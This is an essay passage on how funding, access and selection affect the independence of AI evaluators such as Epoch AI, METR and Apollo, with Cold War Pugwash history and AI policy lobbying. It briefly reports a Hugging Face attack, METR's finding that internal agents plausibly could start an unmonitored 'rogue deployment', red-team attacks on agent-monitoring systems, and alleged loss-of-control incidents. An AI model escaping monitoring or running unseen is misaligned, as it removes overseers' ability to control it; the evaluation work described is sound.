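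Institutes could also limit how much they accept from any one donor. Suppose an institute has a budget of $3 million, with $2.4 million from a single foundation, and its board decides to take no more than a third of its money from any donor. If it can't find new donors, it can keep the remaining $600,000 and accept only $300,000 from the foundation. It would be much more independent, but its budget of $900,000 would support less than a third of its former staff.

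## Judging companies that supply the access: Epoch AI, METR and outside evaluators

An AI company can halt an outside evaluator's work without cutting its funding, because evaluators need unreleased models, training records and conversations with staff that only the company can provide. Organisations have made very different deals to get close to AI companies. Open Philanthropy, the funder now called Coefficient Giving, gave OpenAI money and received a seat on its board. OpenAI paid Epoch AI to build a test for AI models. METR, which investigated the attack on Hugging Face, does not accept money from AI companies but uses their models for free.

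### A seat on OpenAI's board

In 2017 OpenAI, then still a non-profit, approached Open Philanthropy about money for safety research. Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI General Support* (2017) describes the broader deal that the funder proposed. Open Philanthropy would give $10 million a year for three years, and its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board and oversee OpenAI's safety and governance work with one other director. He planned to visit about once a week. Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from this partnership rather than from how OpenAI spent the money.

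It reasoned that a few leading AI organisations would decide how much safety research people could do and how seriously others took it. It expected that if AI transformed the world within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence than groups that worked only on reducing risk. That part of the forecast has held up very well.

Open Philanthropy's decision process is easier to criticise. It judged OpenAI and DeepMind to be the two best candidates, largely on the views of its technical advisers, who included Karnofsky's two housemates from OpenAI. OpenAI staff also reviewed Open Philanthropy's public explanation before it appeared. Open Philanthropy disclosed all this, so readers could allow for the ties, and said it had consulted other organisations too. But for a grant this large, it should also have published an opinion from someone with no personal ties to OpenAI.

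In *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, Hoffman (2017) wrote that Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI was larger than all of its other AI safety grants combined. He argued that OpenAI didn't much need the money and mainly gained an endorsement from people worried about AI. A commenter on *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat* gave a friendlier account, saying that major early backers normally get board seats and that Sam Altman was simply happy to have Open Philanthropy involved. Both accounts fit the view that OpenAI could easily have done without the grant.

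Karnofsky left the board in 2021, when his wife, Daniela Amodei, was co-founding Anthropic with her brother Dario. Helen Toner, who had once worked at Open Philanthropy, joined the board later that year. In November 2023 she and three other directors dismissed Altman. Most of OpenAI's staff threatened to quit, Altman returned within a week, and Toner lost her seat. If a majority of the board couldn't enforce its most important decision, a single director probably had little power to overrule management.

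Karnofsky may still have changed some decisions by arguing in meetings. According to the same forum thread, it is hard to establish what any one board member changed, and legal duties may limit what people can reveal. Open Philanthropy said in 2017 that it would ask whether the partnership made a concrete difference to OpenAI's activities. That was the right question, but outsiders still can't answer it, whereas the endorsement was public from the first day.

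### FrontierMath and its owner

Epoch AI is a non-profit that measures trends in AI. In November 2024 it announced FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard problems written by mathematicians. Epoch kept the problems unpublished so that AI companies could not train their models on them. The following month OpenAI announced its o3 model and said that o3 had solved about a quarter of the problems, compared with fewer than 2% for earlier models.

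OpenAI paid for Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark. According to Epoch's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned 300 problems, owned them and had access to the solutions. Epoch could test any company's models on the problems and publish the scores, but needed OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else. Epoch disclosed the funding around the time of the o3 announcement, but explained OpenAI's ownership and access only in January 2025, after contributors and readers had complained.

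Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch apologised. In a statement quoted in *AI benchmarking organization criticized for waiting to disclose funding from OpenAI* (2025), he said that the contract had stopped Epoch from disclosing the partnership earlier and that Epoch should have negotiated harder. He added, "Our mathematicians deserved to know who might have access to their work." The contract only partly excuses Epoch. Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to disclose OpenAI's role publicly, but according to Epoch AI, the contract did not forbid telling contributors that an AI company was the sponsor. Many of them found out only afterwards. A mathematician who thought AI was already advancing too fast might have refused to help, and Epoch took away that choice even though the contract did not require it to.

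OpenAI had made only a verbal promise not to train its models on the FrontierMath problems. A reader of *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, the forum thread where much of the argument took place, told Epoch to get the promise in writing and offered an even bet that OpenAI would refuse. A company can also gain from a benchmark without training on it, for example by building five versions of a model and releasing the one that does best on the problems. OpenAI staff said they had not used FrontierMath to guide the development of o3 at all.

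Nobody has shown that OpenAI's access distorted a score. The released version of o3 scored only about 10% when Epoch tested it in April 2025, but it differed from the model OpenAI had announced in December, OpenAI had used more computing power for its own test, and the set of problems had changed. Any of these differences could explain the gap between Epoch's result and OpenAI's.

Epoch's main safeguard was a "holdout" set of 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive. Epoch was still finishing this set in January 2025, so nobody could have used it to check the score announced in December. A holdout of this size can also detect only a large unfair advantage. If a model would solve 25% of problems without cheating, chance alone will often move its score on 50 problems by six percentage points. Its score on the 250 problems with known solutions would have to be about 13 points higher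 than its holdout score before chance became an unlikely explanation. A smaller unfair advantage would probably go unnoticed, though it could still put one company ahead of another in a ranking.

Mistakes in the problems themselves are much better documented. In June 2026, Epoch published a corrected version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026).

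### Epoch's rules since then

Epoch now promises to disclose industry funding and data access to the public, and to contributors before they take part. This has very little downside. A sponsor that insists on secrecy may take its money elsewhere, but Epoch would not have lost any honest research by asking for openness in 2024.

Epoch AI's *Funders* lists OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic among its past and present clients. Epoch says OpenAI hired it in 2026 to audit FrontierMath's data. Before taking on a project, Epoch says, it considers whether it will have full editorial independence. It also aims to charge at least as much as consultancies do, so that it doesn't subsidise its clients. It gives no prices for these contracts, so readers can't tell how much it depends on these companies.

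Coefficient Giving accounts for about $48 million of the roughly $50 million in donations that Epoch itemises, including $22.7 million in October 2026. Epoch could probably survive losing any one AI company as a client, but losing Coefficient Giving would be disastrous.

Epoch also invests part of its funds in AI and semiconductor shares because it expects them to gain value in the futures where its work matters most. The hedge makes sense financially, but Epoch will profit if investors, who read its forecasts, become more excited about AI. Epoch could hold other assets and lose only some of the hedge.

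### METR's funding and its free access

METR says it took no payment from OpenAI for its August 2026 report on the Hugging Face attack. Donors fund its work. In 2024 the Audacious Project, which collects large donations for ambitious charities, awarded it about $17 million, according to PulseAugur's *METR and RAND receive $38M from Audacious Project for AI safety evaluations*. In August 2026 METR announced about $71 million in new commitments over six months.

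METR accepts free use of AI companies' models but not their cash. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that AVERI, a non-profit led by the former OpenAI researcher Miles Brundage, likewise refuses cash from leading AI companies and their executives but accepts credits for using the models of six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic.

Free credits are a smaller conflict of interest than cash because an evaluator can't pay salaries with them. A donor could end the financial dependence by paying for the credits. But no donor can buy METR access to a model that OpenAI hasn't released, so METR depends on the companies' goodwill no matter how much money it has.

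METR has still published unwelcome findings. For its first Frontier Risk Report, it examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), it concluded that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", running on their own without any human knowing. METR's staff also spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's systems for monitoring its agents and, with a colleague from Redwood Research, did the same at OpenAI. They found new vulnerabilities at both companies. These reports are good evidence that METR doesn't just write what its hosts want, but they can't show what it might have written if it didn't risk losing access.

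Much of the evidence METR relies on remains secret. According to METR (2025), Anthropic gave it internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees for a 2025 review of an Anthropic report. METR tries to mark the conclusions that depend on such evidence. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) notes that Anthropic's report drew heavily on unpublished tests and an internal survey, and that METR had not examined whether Anthropic was right to leave them out. Readers therefore know that evidence is missing, but they have no outside judgement on whether the omission was justified.

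SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. An accountant who had dated or lived with the people she was auditing would normally have to step aside. SE Gyges adds that METR has too few staff and no power that Anthropic couldn't take away. The comparison with accountants is fair, but strict rules would exclude many of the people who understand these systems. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, for example, used to work at OpenAI and DeepMind. METR could at least keep staff with close personal ties to a company off the team that assesses it.

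A post by the writer Kevin Bass spread in September, claiming that Dustin Moskovitz's shares in Anthropic helped to fund METR through his foundation and Coefficient Giving. This would make METR a conflicted judge of Anthropic. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted* reports that the post drew nearly 5 million views, but says Protos had not checked whether it was true. Moskovitz says his foundation holds the shares and he does not personally benefit from them. To judge how serious the conflict is, readers would need to know how much of METR's money comes from people or foundations that own Anthropic shares, and Protos gives no figure.

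### Commercial evaluators

Some companies evaluate AI models commercially. Anthropic is working with Faculty, the AI business of the consultancy Accenture, on testing its models. A consultancy has many other clients and can hire quickly, so losing one AI company would not ruin it as it might ruin a small charity. But it also hopes to sell more work to the same client, and a damning public report would make that less likely.

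OpenAI is working with Goodfire, a company that studies how AI models work internally. Goodfire will share its findings mainly with OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also relays a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire's refusal is to its credit, but the founders of any evaluator that might receive such an offer have a strong reason to stay on good terms with the buyer.

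Contract work is useful if OpenAI wants to find faults in its models, but it helps the public much less because OpenAI receives most of the findings and decides what to do about them.

### Putting evaluators inside the companies

Until recently, outsiders mostly tested the final version of a model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such testing could not have caught the behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack, because that behaviour arose much earlier in development. A company's own staff may use a dangerous model for months before customers do. The danger also depends on whether the company monitors the model properly, which testing the model alone can't reveal.

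In September, Dario Amodei proposed "ongoing, employee-like access", and Altman promised to match it. Later that month, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence and also pledged in it to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. The accord is voluntary and unenforceable, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026), so a company that ignored it would face embarrassment rather than a penalty.

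Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators should hold no shares in the company they examine. Anthropic began giving METR access in October, and Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three levels of access for evaluators. Those at the lowest level study a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those at the middle level see more and can publish without approval, though Anthropic can black out some details. Only METR has the highest level, with office space and about as much access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. SecureBio, a non-profit that reviews the biological and chemical weapons part of Anthropic's risk report, is at the lowest level. A reader who sees that outsiders have reviewed the report could easily miss this difference in access.

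OpenAI announced its programme on 16 November, with Apollo Research, METR, Goodfire and the research group Transluce. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says six Apollo staff will spend four months investigating whether OpenAI's models try to undermine the company's control over them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception.

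The table compares METR's terms at Anthropic with Apollo's at OpenAI. The description of Apollo's terms is based partly on UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the evaluator | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| How long it lasts | Amodei pledged ongoing access | Four months |
| What it can see | Most internal systems, but no customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Code, data and training records relevant to agreed questions, models and periods |
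| Whom it can talk to | Anthropic has told its staff to share information | Employees whom OpenAI has approved |
| Who controls publication | METR, subject to narrow redactions that it can challenge publicly | Apollo, subject to redactions that can cover the evidence for its conclusions |

Apollo's terms stop OpenAI from removing a finding merely because it is unfavourable, but a stricter rule covers information from employees. If an engineer told Apollo that a monitoring system was off for a weekend, for example, Apollo could publish this only if OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo established it independently. If OpenAI refused to confirm it, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The rule keeps unverified gossip out of safety reports, but it also gives OpenAI some control over the most embarrassing kind of evidence.

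Several researchers said the programme fell short of what Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Tomek Korbak, one of the safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in October, called Altman's pledge "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to walk back. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of evaluation, that assessors can ask to meet other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

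Mowshowitz welcomes the programme and the choice of evaluators but agrees that the access is not employee-like. That seems right, because an employee who had to involve the company before any serious talk with an unapproved colleague would get little done. But OpenAI did not have to admit anyone, and even narrow access to training records is more than most outsiders had a year earlier.

It was too soon in December to know what the evaluators would find at OpenAI. Apollo's four months could not end before mid-March 2027. By 5 November, METR had published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report, continuing work it began before the pledge.

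### What research on medical sponsors suggests

Medicine has much better evidence than AI on what happens when a company pays for research on its own products. The Cochrane review *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) combined 75 papers that compared company-sponsored drug and device studies with others. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to report that a treatment worked, and 1.34 times as likely to reach favourable conclusions (plausible range 1.19 to 1.51). At a ratio of 1.34, if half of independent studies reached favourable conclusions, about two-thirds of sponsored ones would.

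Sponsored studies did no worse than others on most standard measures of quality, and did better on blinding. The bias may therefore come from choices those measures don't cover, such as comparing a new drug with a weak dose of an old one. The sponsored studies' conclusions also agreed less often with their results. Some of the difference could be innocent, since companies prefer to pay for trials of drugs they expect to work.

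This evidence applies most directly when an AI company pays an evaluator to judge its product and influences the design of the test. FrontierMath resembles that case in some respects, but a benchmark produces a score rather than an opinion, and Epoch was free to publish other companies' scores. The evidence applies less to METR, which takes no cash from the companies. METR's donors may push it towards reporting dangers, because people worried about AI are more likely to give to an evaluator that keeps finding them. Nobody has counted enough AI evaluations to say which pressure is stronger.

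The Cochrane figures also don't measure the effect of choosing the evaluator, which could matter even if everyone is honest. Suppose experience suggests that four equally competent organisations would object to a borderline safety plan 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the time. The chance of an objection is 50% if the evaluator is drawn at random, but 20% if the company picks the one least likely to object.

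### Who should choose and pay

Evidence on this question comes from a two-year experiment in Gujarat, India, where factories normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013, *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*). For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central pool and checked part of their work. Those auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories then polluted less. Because the experiment changed several things at once, it's unclear how much of the improvement came from the method of payment. Auditors could also measure smoke with an instrument, while nobody has an equally reliable way to measure whether an AI model is hiding its intentions.

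AI companies could copy the central pool by paying a levy to a fund that hires the evaluators. Brundage has mentioned pooled industry funding as one way to pay for large-scale auditing. A levy of 0.1% on a company with $50 billion in annual revenue would bring in $50 million a year, which is comparable to what METR raised in six months. But the levy would do little for the evaluators' independence if the companies ran the fund.

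Random assignment needs a supply of evaluators, which doesn't exist yet. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that METR has struggled to hire enough researchers despite having money. If only three organisations can assess a certain danger and two have close ties to the company, only one is eligible and the assignment can't be random. A fund could start by training people, and for a few years it might have to let evaluators with old ties work if people without such ties supervise them.

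Public bodies could evaluate AI models themselves. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, some of whom work inside the banks they watch. The American regulator of national banks gets most of its money from fees on those banks, so taxpayers don't have to fund public supervision. But a bank can't dismiss its supervisor, and the supervisor can order it to stop a dangerous practice, while METR can only publish a report. A government evaluator would face political pressure, particularly under a president who wants AI to advance quickly, and it would have to compete with AI companies' salaries. If public inspectors and independent non-profits checked some of the same models, it would be harder for one government or company to suppress a finding.

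Illinois has an audit law for AI developers. Unlike a pledge, a legal duty still binds a company when the findings become inconvenient. But if the company chooses and pays its auditor, it can reward leniency, much as the factories in Gujarat could. Lawsuits can also force companies to hand over evidence. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November, alleging 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. Lawyers can demand internal messages that no embedded evaluator is allowed to read, though usually only after something has gone wrong.

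Companies could make the present arrangements more independent without waiting for a law. They could agree to give evaluators three months' notice before ending their access, except after a serious security breach, and let them publish during that time. Companies could still protect their trade secrets, but an evaluator that found something awful would have three months to finish investigating, even if the company then gave notice.

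## Seeking influence on governments: Pugwash and AI policy

An evaluator inside an AI company can publish a warning, but usually only a government can make the company stop. People worried about human survival have tried to influence governments since 1945, and they have disagreed about how closely to work with them. An adviser with access to officials hears about decisions early and can argue against them in private, but she risks losing that access if she criticises the decisions in public.

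### Washington, Chicago and Trafalgar Square

Atomic scientists formed several groups after Hiroshima, and the Federation of Atomic Scientists, soon renamed the Federation of American Scientists, did the lobbying in Washington. It first opposed a bill that would have given military officers a large role in running atomic energy. The historian Alice Kimball Smith describes in *A Peril and a Hope* (1965) how the scientists briefed members of Congress and journalists and supported a rival bill. Legislators had good reason to listen, since few other people in Washington could explain the physics. In 1946 Congress put a civilian commission in charge. But the commission then built thousands of nuclear weapons, and the United Nations failed to agree on international control of atomic energy, which was the scientists' larger hope.

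The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* addressed the public from Chicago. Beard and Bronson write that its founders thought politicians would act responsibly only under public pressure. In 1947 it printed the first Doomsday Clock on its cover, set at seven minutes to midnight. After the first Soviet nuclear test in 1949, its editor moved the hands to three minutes to midnight. The clock has made the danger familiar to millions of people. But it doesn't correspond to any probability, and it would be very hard to trace a particular government decision to it.

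In Britain, Bertrand Russell helped found the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament, a conventional pressure group, and then in 1960 the Committee of 100, which deliberately broke the law. He explained that newspapers were getting used to the campaign's activities and would have to report civil disobedience. He also wanted to show people that they were not powerless. In September 1961 police arrested more than 1,300 people at a sit-down in Trafalgar Square, and Russell, aged 89, spent a week in prison. The protesters got publicity but did not get Britain to give up its nuclear weapons.

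The three approaches could help one another, since a lobbyist benefits when voters already care about her subject, but they could also conflict. For example, Russell was organising sit-down protests while he chaired the committee behind the Pugwash conferences, whose American participants were trying to convince their government that they were respectable.

### How the Pugwash meetings worked

The first conference took place in July 1957 in the village of Pugwash, Nova Scotia. Twenty-two participants, mostly scientists, came from both sides of the Cold War. They attended as individuals rather than as representatives of their countries, and kept the press out of their discussions. The organisers published a general statement afterwards without revealing who had said what.

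Many Pugwash participants had close ties to their governments. The engineer Jerome Wiesner attended the Moscow conference in late 1960 and became President Kennedy's science adviser a few weeks later. Soviet scientists needed official approval to take part, and reported back. An American could therefore try out an idea on a Soviet physicist without committing the United States to it. If the physicist liked the idea, both men could take it to decision-makers at home, and neither government had to withdraw an offer if he found a flaw.

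Such a channel is useful only if the governments want to agree. In 1967, after a Pugwash meeting in Paris, two Frenchmen carried messages between Washington and Hanoi, with Henry Kissinger, then a Harvard professor, as the American contact. The messages were delivered but did not end the war.

### Cyrus Eaton's money and the charge of Soviet influence

The industrialist Cyrus Eaton, who was born in Pugwash, hosted and paid for the first conference. He also praised the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev, attacked American foreign policy and, in 1960, received the Soviet Union's Lenin Peace Prize. American participants feared that officials would attribute his opinions to them. The conferences came to rely less on his money. Host countries paid for many later meetings, and American scientists turned to foundations such as Ford.

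The new funders had interests too. The Soviet Academy of Sciences was a state body, and from 1966 the Ford Foundation's president was McGeorge Bundy, who had just left the White House as national security adviser. But the two funders were on opposite sides of the Cold War, so neither could easily steer the whole organisation.

The suspicion continued after Pugwash moved away from Eaton. In 1961 the staff of a US Senate subcommittee on internal security published a hostile analysis that presented the conferences as useful to Soviet propaganda. The charge had some merit, because the Soviet government chose its delegates, who could not openly criticise it. Joseph Rotblat, the physicist who ran Pugwash for many years, said in a 1998 lecture that a few Soviet participants had obviously come to push the party line but that most were genuine scientists.

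To reach the Soviet government, Pugwash's organisers had to work with people it trusted, so they could not have avoided this problem by inviting only independent Russians. A dissident physicist could have spoken more freely, but he couldn't have told the Americans what the Kremlin might accept.

### Did Pugwash produce treaties?

Beard and Bronson credit the Pugwash conferences with "vital background work" for the 1963 Partial Nuclear Test Ban Treaty, the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention. The evidence for this contribution is stronger for some of the agreements than for others. Rotblat and Pugwash shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize.

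In the test ban talks, the United States wanted to inspect Soviet territory for secret underground tests, but the Soviet Union regarded inspection as spying. At a Pugwash conference in London in September 1962, American and Soviet scientists proposed sealed, automatic earthquake detectors, or "black boxes", which could replace many of the visits. Khrushchev offered to accept three of these stations that December, which is good evidence that the conference's idea reached him. But the two governments couldn't agree on the number of inspections, and the 1963 treaty left underground tests legal, so the black boxes weren't needed.

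In *Resisting the Bomb* (1997), the historian Lawrence Wittner gives public protest much of the credit for the test ban. In 1958, for example, the chemist Linus Pauling presented the United Nations with a petition against testing signed by more than 9,000 scientists. Fear of fallout and the Cuban missile crisis both gave leaders reasons to want a treaty. If Wittner is right, outsiders did more than the scientists' private meetings to bring it about.

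Pugwash has a stronger claim to some credit for the 1972 treaty limiting defences against ballistic missiles. American scientists argued at Pugwash in 1964 that such defences would only lead the other side to build more missiles. Their Soviet colleagues were sceptical, and in 1967 the Soviet premier still thought it absurd to object to defence. Matthew Evangelista, a political scientist who used Soviet sources for *Unarmed Forces* (1999), argues that repeated conversations at Pugwash and in a smaller Soviet-American study group persuaded influential Soviet scientists, who then helped to change official thinking. Cost also mattered, as did the American decision to build its own missile defence. Still, Evangelista identifies people who changed their minds and whose leaders listened to them, and no one has produced evidence this strong that nuclear winter research affected a treaty.

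Scientists who met through Pugwash also worked on controlling biological weapons. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly expanded its weapons programme. Trust between scientists had helped to prepare the agreement, but it could not replace inspection.

### What access costs

Insiders may moderate their views to keep their access. The historian Paul Rubinson argues in *Redefining Science* (2016) that American scientists who wanted influence during the Cold War tended to make technical objections to nuclear weapons and leave out the moral ones. A sincere adviser can end up doing the same even if no one threatens her.

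Suppose officials take an adviser's private advice on one decision in ten, and she expects them to consult her on ten more. Keeping her access would then change one decision on average. She learns of a bad plan that she has a 10% chance of stopping in private and a 50% chance of stopping by going to the press, which would end her access. Going to the press would gain 0.4 of a decision and lose one, so she should stay private unless this plan is at least two and a half times as important as usual. But she could repeat this reasoning every time and never tell the public anything.

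Insiders reply that outsiders keep their principles but change very little. This is fairly true of the Committee of 100, but not of Pauling's petition. Outsiders can make politicians want to act, while insiders are better placed to work out terms a government can accept. This division of labour fails if the insiders settle for too little and the outsiders don't find out in time to object.

### Fellows in congressional offices

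Open Philanthropy sought influence inside OpenAI through a seat on its board, and it also paid for expertise inside government. Politico reported in October 2023 that the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit that Open Philanthropy largely funded, was paying fellows to work on AI policy in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Critics told Politico that this network would draw attention to speculative risks of extinction and away from present harms such as discrimination. They also feared that it would promote licensing rules that suited the largest AI companies.

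Horizon replied that it takes no policy positions, and that the offices choose their fellows and direct their work. That is a good answer to the suspicion that a donor was giving orders to congressional staff, but it doesn't fully answer the concern about selection. An office that can't afford an AI expert may take whichever one it can get for free, and a fellow who already agrees with the donor may promote the donor's views without being told to.

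In December 2023 Politico reported on a similar arrangement, in which the American Association for the Advancement of Science had placed AI fellows in Congress with support from companies including Microsoft, OpenAI and Google. Those companies had a much more direct financial interest in the resulting laws than Open Philanthropy did.

The Federation's lobbyists had argued openly for their own position. A fellow works for a legislator, so she can explain what a clause would do but can't campaign against her boss. The legislator's office could at least tell visitors who pays her. Congress could also hire experts itself, as it did until 1995 through the Office of Technology Assessment, which cost roughly $20 million a year. The parties would argue about appointments, but legislators could get expert advice without relying on donors to fund it.

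### OpenAI's subpoenas

Companies can still put pressure on outsiders, who have no access to lose. In 2025 OpenAI used its court battle with Elon Musk to subpoena documents from at least seven non-profits that had criticised it, according to NBC News. One of them was Encode, which campaigns for AI regulation. Its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, said a sheriff's deputy had come to his home with a subpoena that covered private messages about SB 53, the Californian AI law that Encode was promoting.

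OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said the company wanted to know who was funding Encode, which had filed a brief supporting part of Musk's case. OpenAI suspected that Musk, who owns a competing AI company, was behind some of its critics. Calvin said Musk was not funding Encode.

It was reasonable for OpenAI to ask about Musk's money, since the Future of Life Institute, which also received a demand from OpenAI, had accepted $10 million from him in 2015. But Encode could have answered with a sworn statement about its funding, and its messages about a state bill had little to do with Musk's lawsuit. A small charity must pay a lawyer even to refuse such a demand, so other critics may decide to stay out of lawsuits or debates over legislation.

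Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote publicly that the subpoenas didn't "seem great" and that he might be risking his career. His comment was far milder than Calvin's, but harder to dismiss as an opponent's because he worked at OpenAI.

### Money in the 2026 elections

In August 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz launched Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate that spending with candidates. It started with over $100 million in backing, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*, and its backers included OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Leading the Future wanted light national rules for AI, while Public First, which Dario Amodei and Anthropic helped to fund, supported candidates who wanted stricter rules.

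Public First spent more than $63 million on the midterms and Leading the Future at least $54 million, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Some donors also gave through other channels. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler report in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* that Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz contributed $116 million in all, mainly to Republicans, and that Brockman and his wife gave $50 million.

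The most expensive contest was a Democratic primary in New York. Alex Bores, who wrote the state's AI law, lost in June after Leading the Future spent $8 million against him. Miller and colleagues describe him as "buried by Big Tech's coffers", but by NDTV Profit's figures Public First spent $15 million on his side. His opponents did not outspend his supporters, so money alone can't explain his defeat. Bores thought the spending had drawn attention to AI.

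The networks' overall results are a poor guide to the effect of their spending. Of the 48 candidates Leading the Future backed, 41 won, compared with 10 of Public First's 17, but many of Leading the Future's candidates were in safe seats. Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026), as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), found that only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending went to contested general elections. It also found that Leading the Future had routed more than $30 million through new Delaware corporations, which a watchdog alleges broke disclosure rules.

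By autumn some industry donors were retreating. Brockman backed out of giving a further $25 million, and Meta took back $25 million of the $65 million it had put into politics. Public First helped elect legislators who wrote state AI laws in Colorado and California. But it was an unusual outsider, because it campaigned for stricter rules with money from a company those rules would cover.

### Anthropic's draft bill

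Anthropic has long argued that a leading AI company gains access to policymakers in Washington and can use it to press for safety. That argument was tested on 16 October 2026, when Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating privately in Congress.

Anthropic's earlier record on state laws was fairly good. In 2025 Amodei called a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation "too blunt" (CNA, *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'*). Anthropic then supported California's SB 53, though it preferred a federal law (The Decoder, *Anthropic supports California's AI law*). In June 2026 it still said states should keep full authority unless Congress passed a strong law.

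The draft would have required independent evaluation, security measures and incident reports. But it would have let the government block a model only if there was a foreseeable and imminent danger above SB 53's thresholds, such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The Commerce Department would have had to persuade a federal court, which would have given the department's judgement no special weight. Wiblin notes that any order would have expired after 45 days. The draft would also have overridden state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, including most of SB 53.

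Several critics of the draft were Anthropic's allies or had ties to it. Bores, whom Anthropic's money had supported a few months earlier, complained that the draft was weaker than the company's own June proposals. Calvin, whose organisation had worked for SB 53 alongside Anthropic, said the draft made him "viscerally angry" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). In Hashim's *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (2026), Nat Purser of AVERI, which uses Anthropic's models for free, objected that the draft replaced state laws with a federal system that could not adapt. Wiblin called the bill "really wrong-headed" and urged Anthropic's staff to say so too. His organisation, 80,000 Hours, has received much of its funding from Coefficient Giving, whose main donor's foundation holds Anthropic shares.

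Access and money clearly had not silenced these critics, but anyone who had been silenced would be much harder to find. They also needed a leak to see the text, because Anthropic had shown it only to a small number of congressional offices.

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI was less severe. In comments quoted in thezvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, he called the draft "pretty reasonable" and more than other leading AI companies had offered. But he thought it weaker in key ways than the FRONTIER Act, the House bill on advanced AI, and was surprised that evaluators would not need a government licence. Without licences, he said, evaluators would compete to offer companies the least bothersome audits.

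Anthropic had a reason to fear giving officials more discretion. According to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress*, the Trump administration had banned the company from Pentagon contracts in February and forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June. Wiblin accepts this concern but would improve the proposal by also letting state attorneys general ask the court for an order. A hostile president could then neither shut Anthropic down on a whim nor prevent everyone else from acting against a dangerous company.

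### How Anthropic answered

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied within days. He said the wording on state laws was not precise enough and that the company would revise it. He defended court approval as a protection against abuse, comparing it to the rules for urgent dangers at work. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, thezvi answers that workplace regulators can get a temporary court order without first notifying the employer, and that mistakes with advanced AI may be irreversible. Cimino also defended the thresholds by pointing out that California already used them. Those thresholds would have excluded the Hugging Face attack, but the draft required companies to report a model that broke into outside systems.

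In a later reply to Calvin, which thezvi reproduces in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Amodei conceded some mistakes but argued that Anthropic had made sacrifices for safety, such as supporting SB 53 when regulation was unpopular and holding back its Mythos models for months. He said Anthropic's example was much more effective because the company was a leading one. This may well be true of safety practices that competitors can copy, but it is a weaker defence of the draft, because the company's own allies did not want anyone to follow that example.

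On 30 November Amodei published new proposals in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). The table compares them with the draft, using details from Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

| | Leaked draft, October | Amodei's proposals, November |
|---|---|---|
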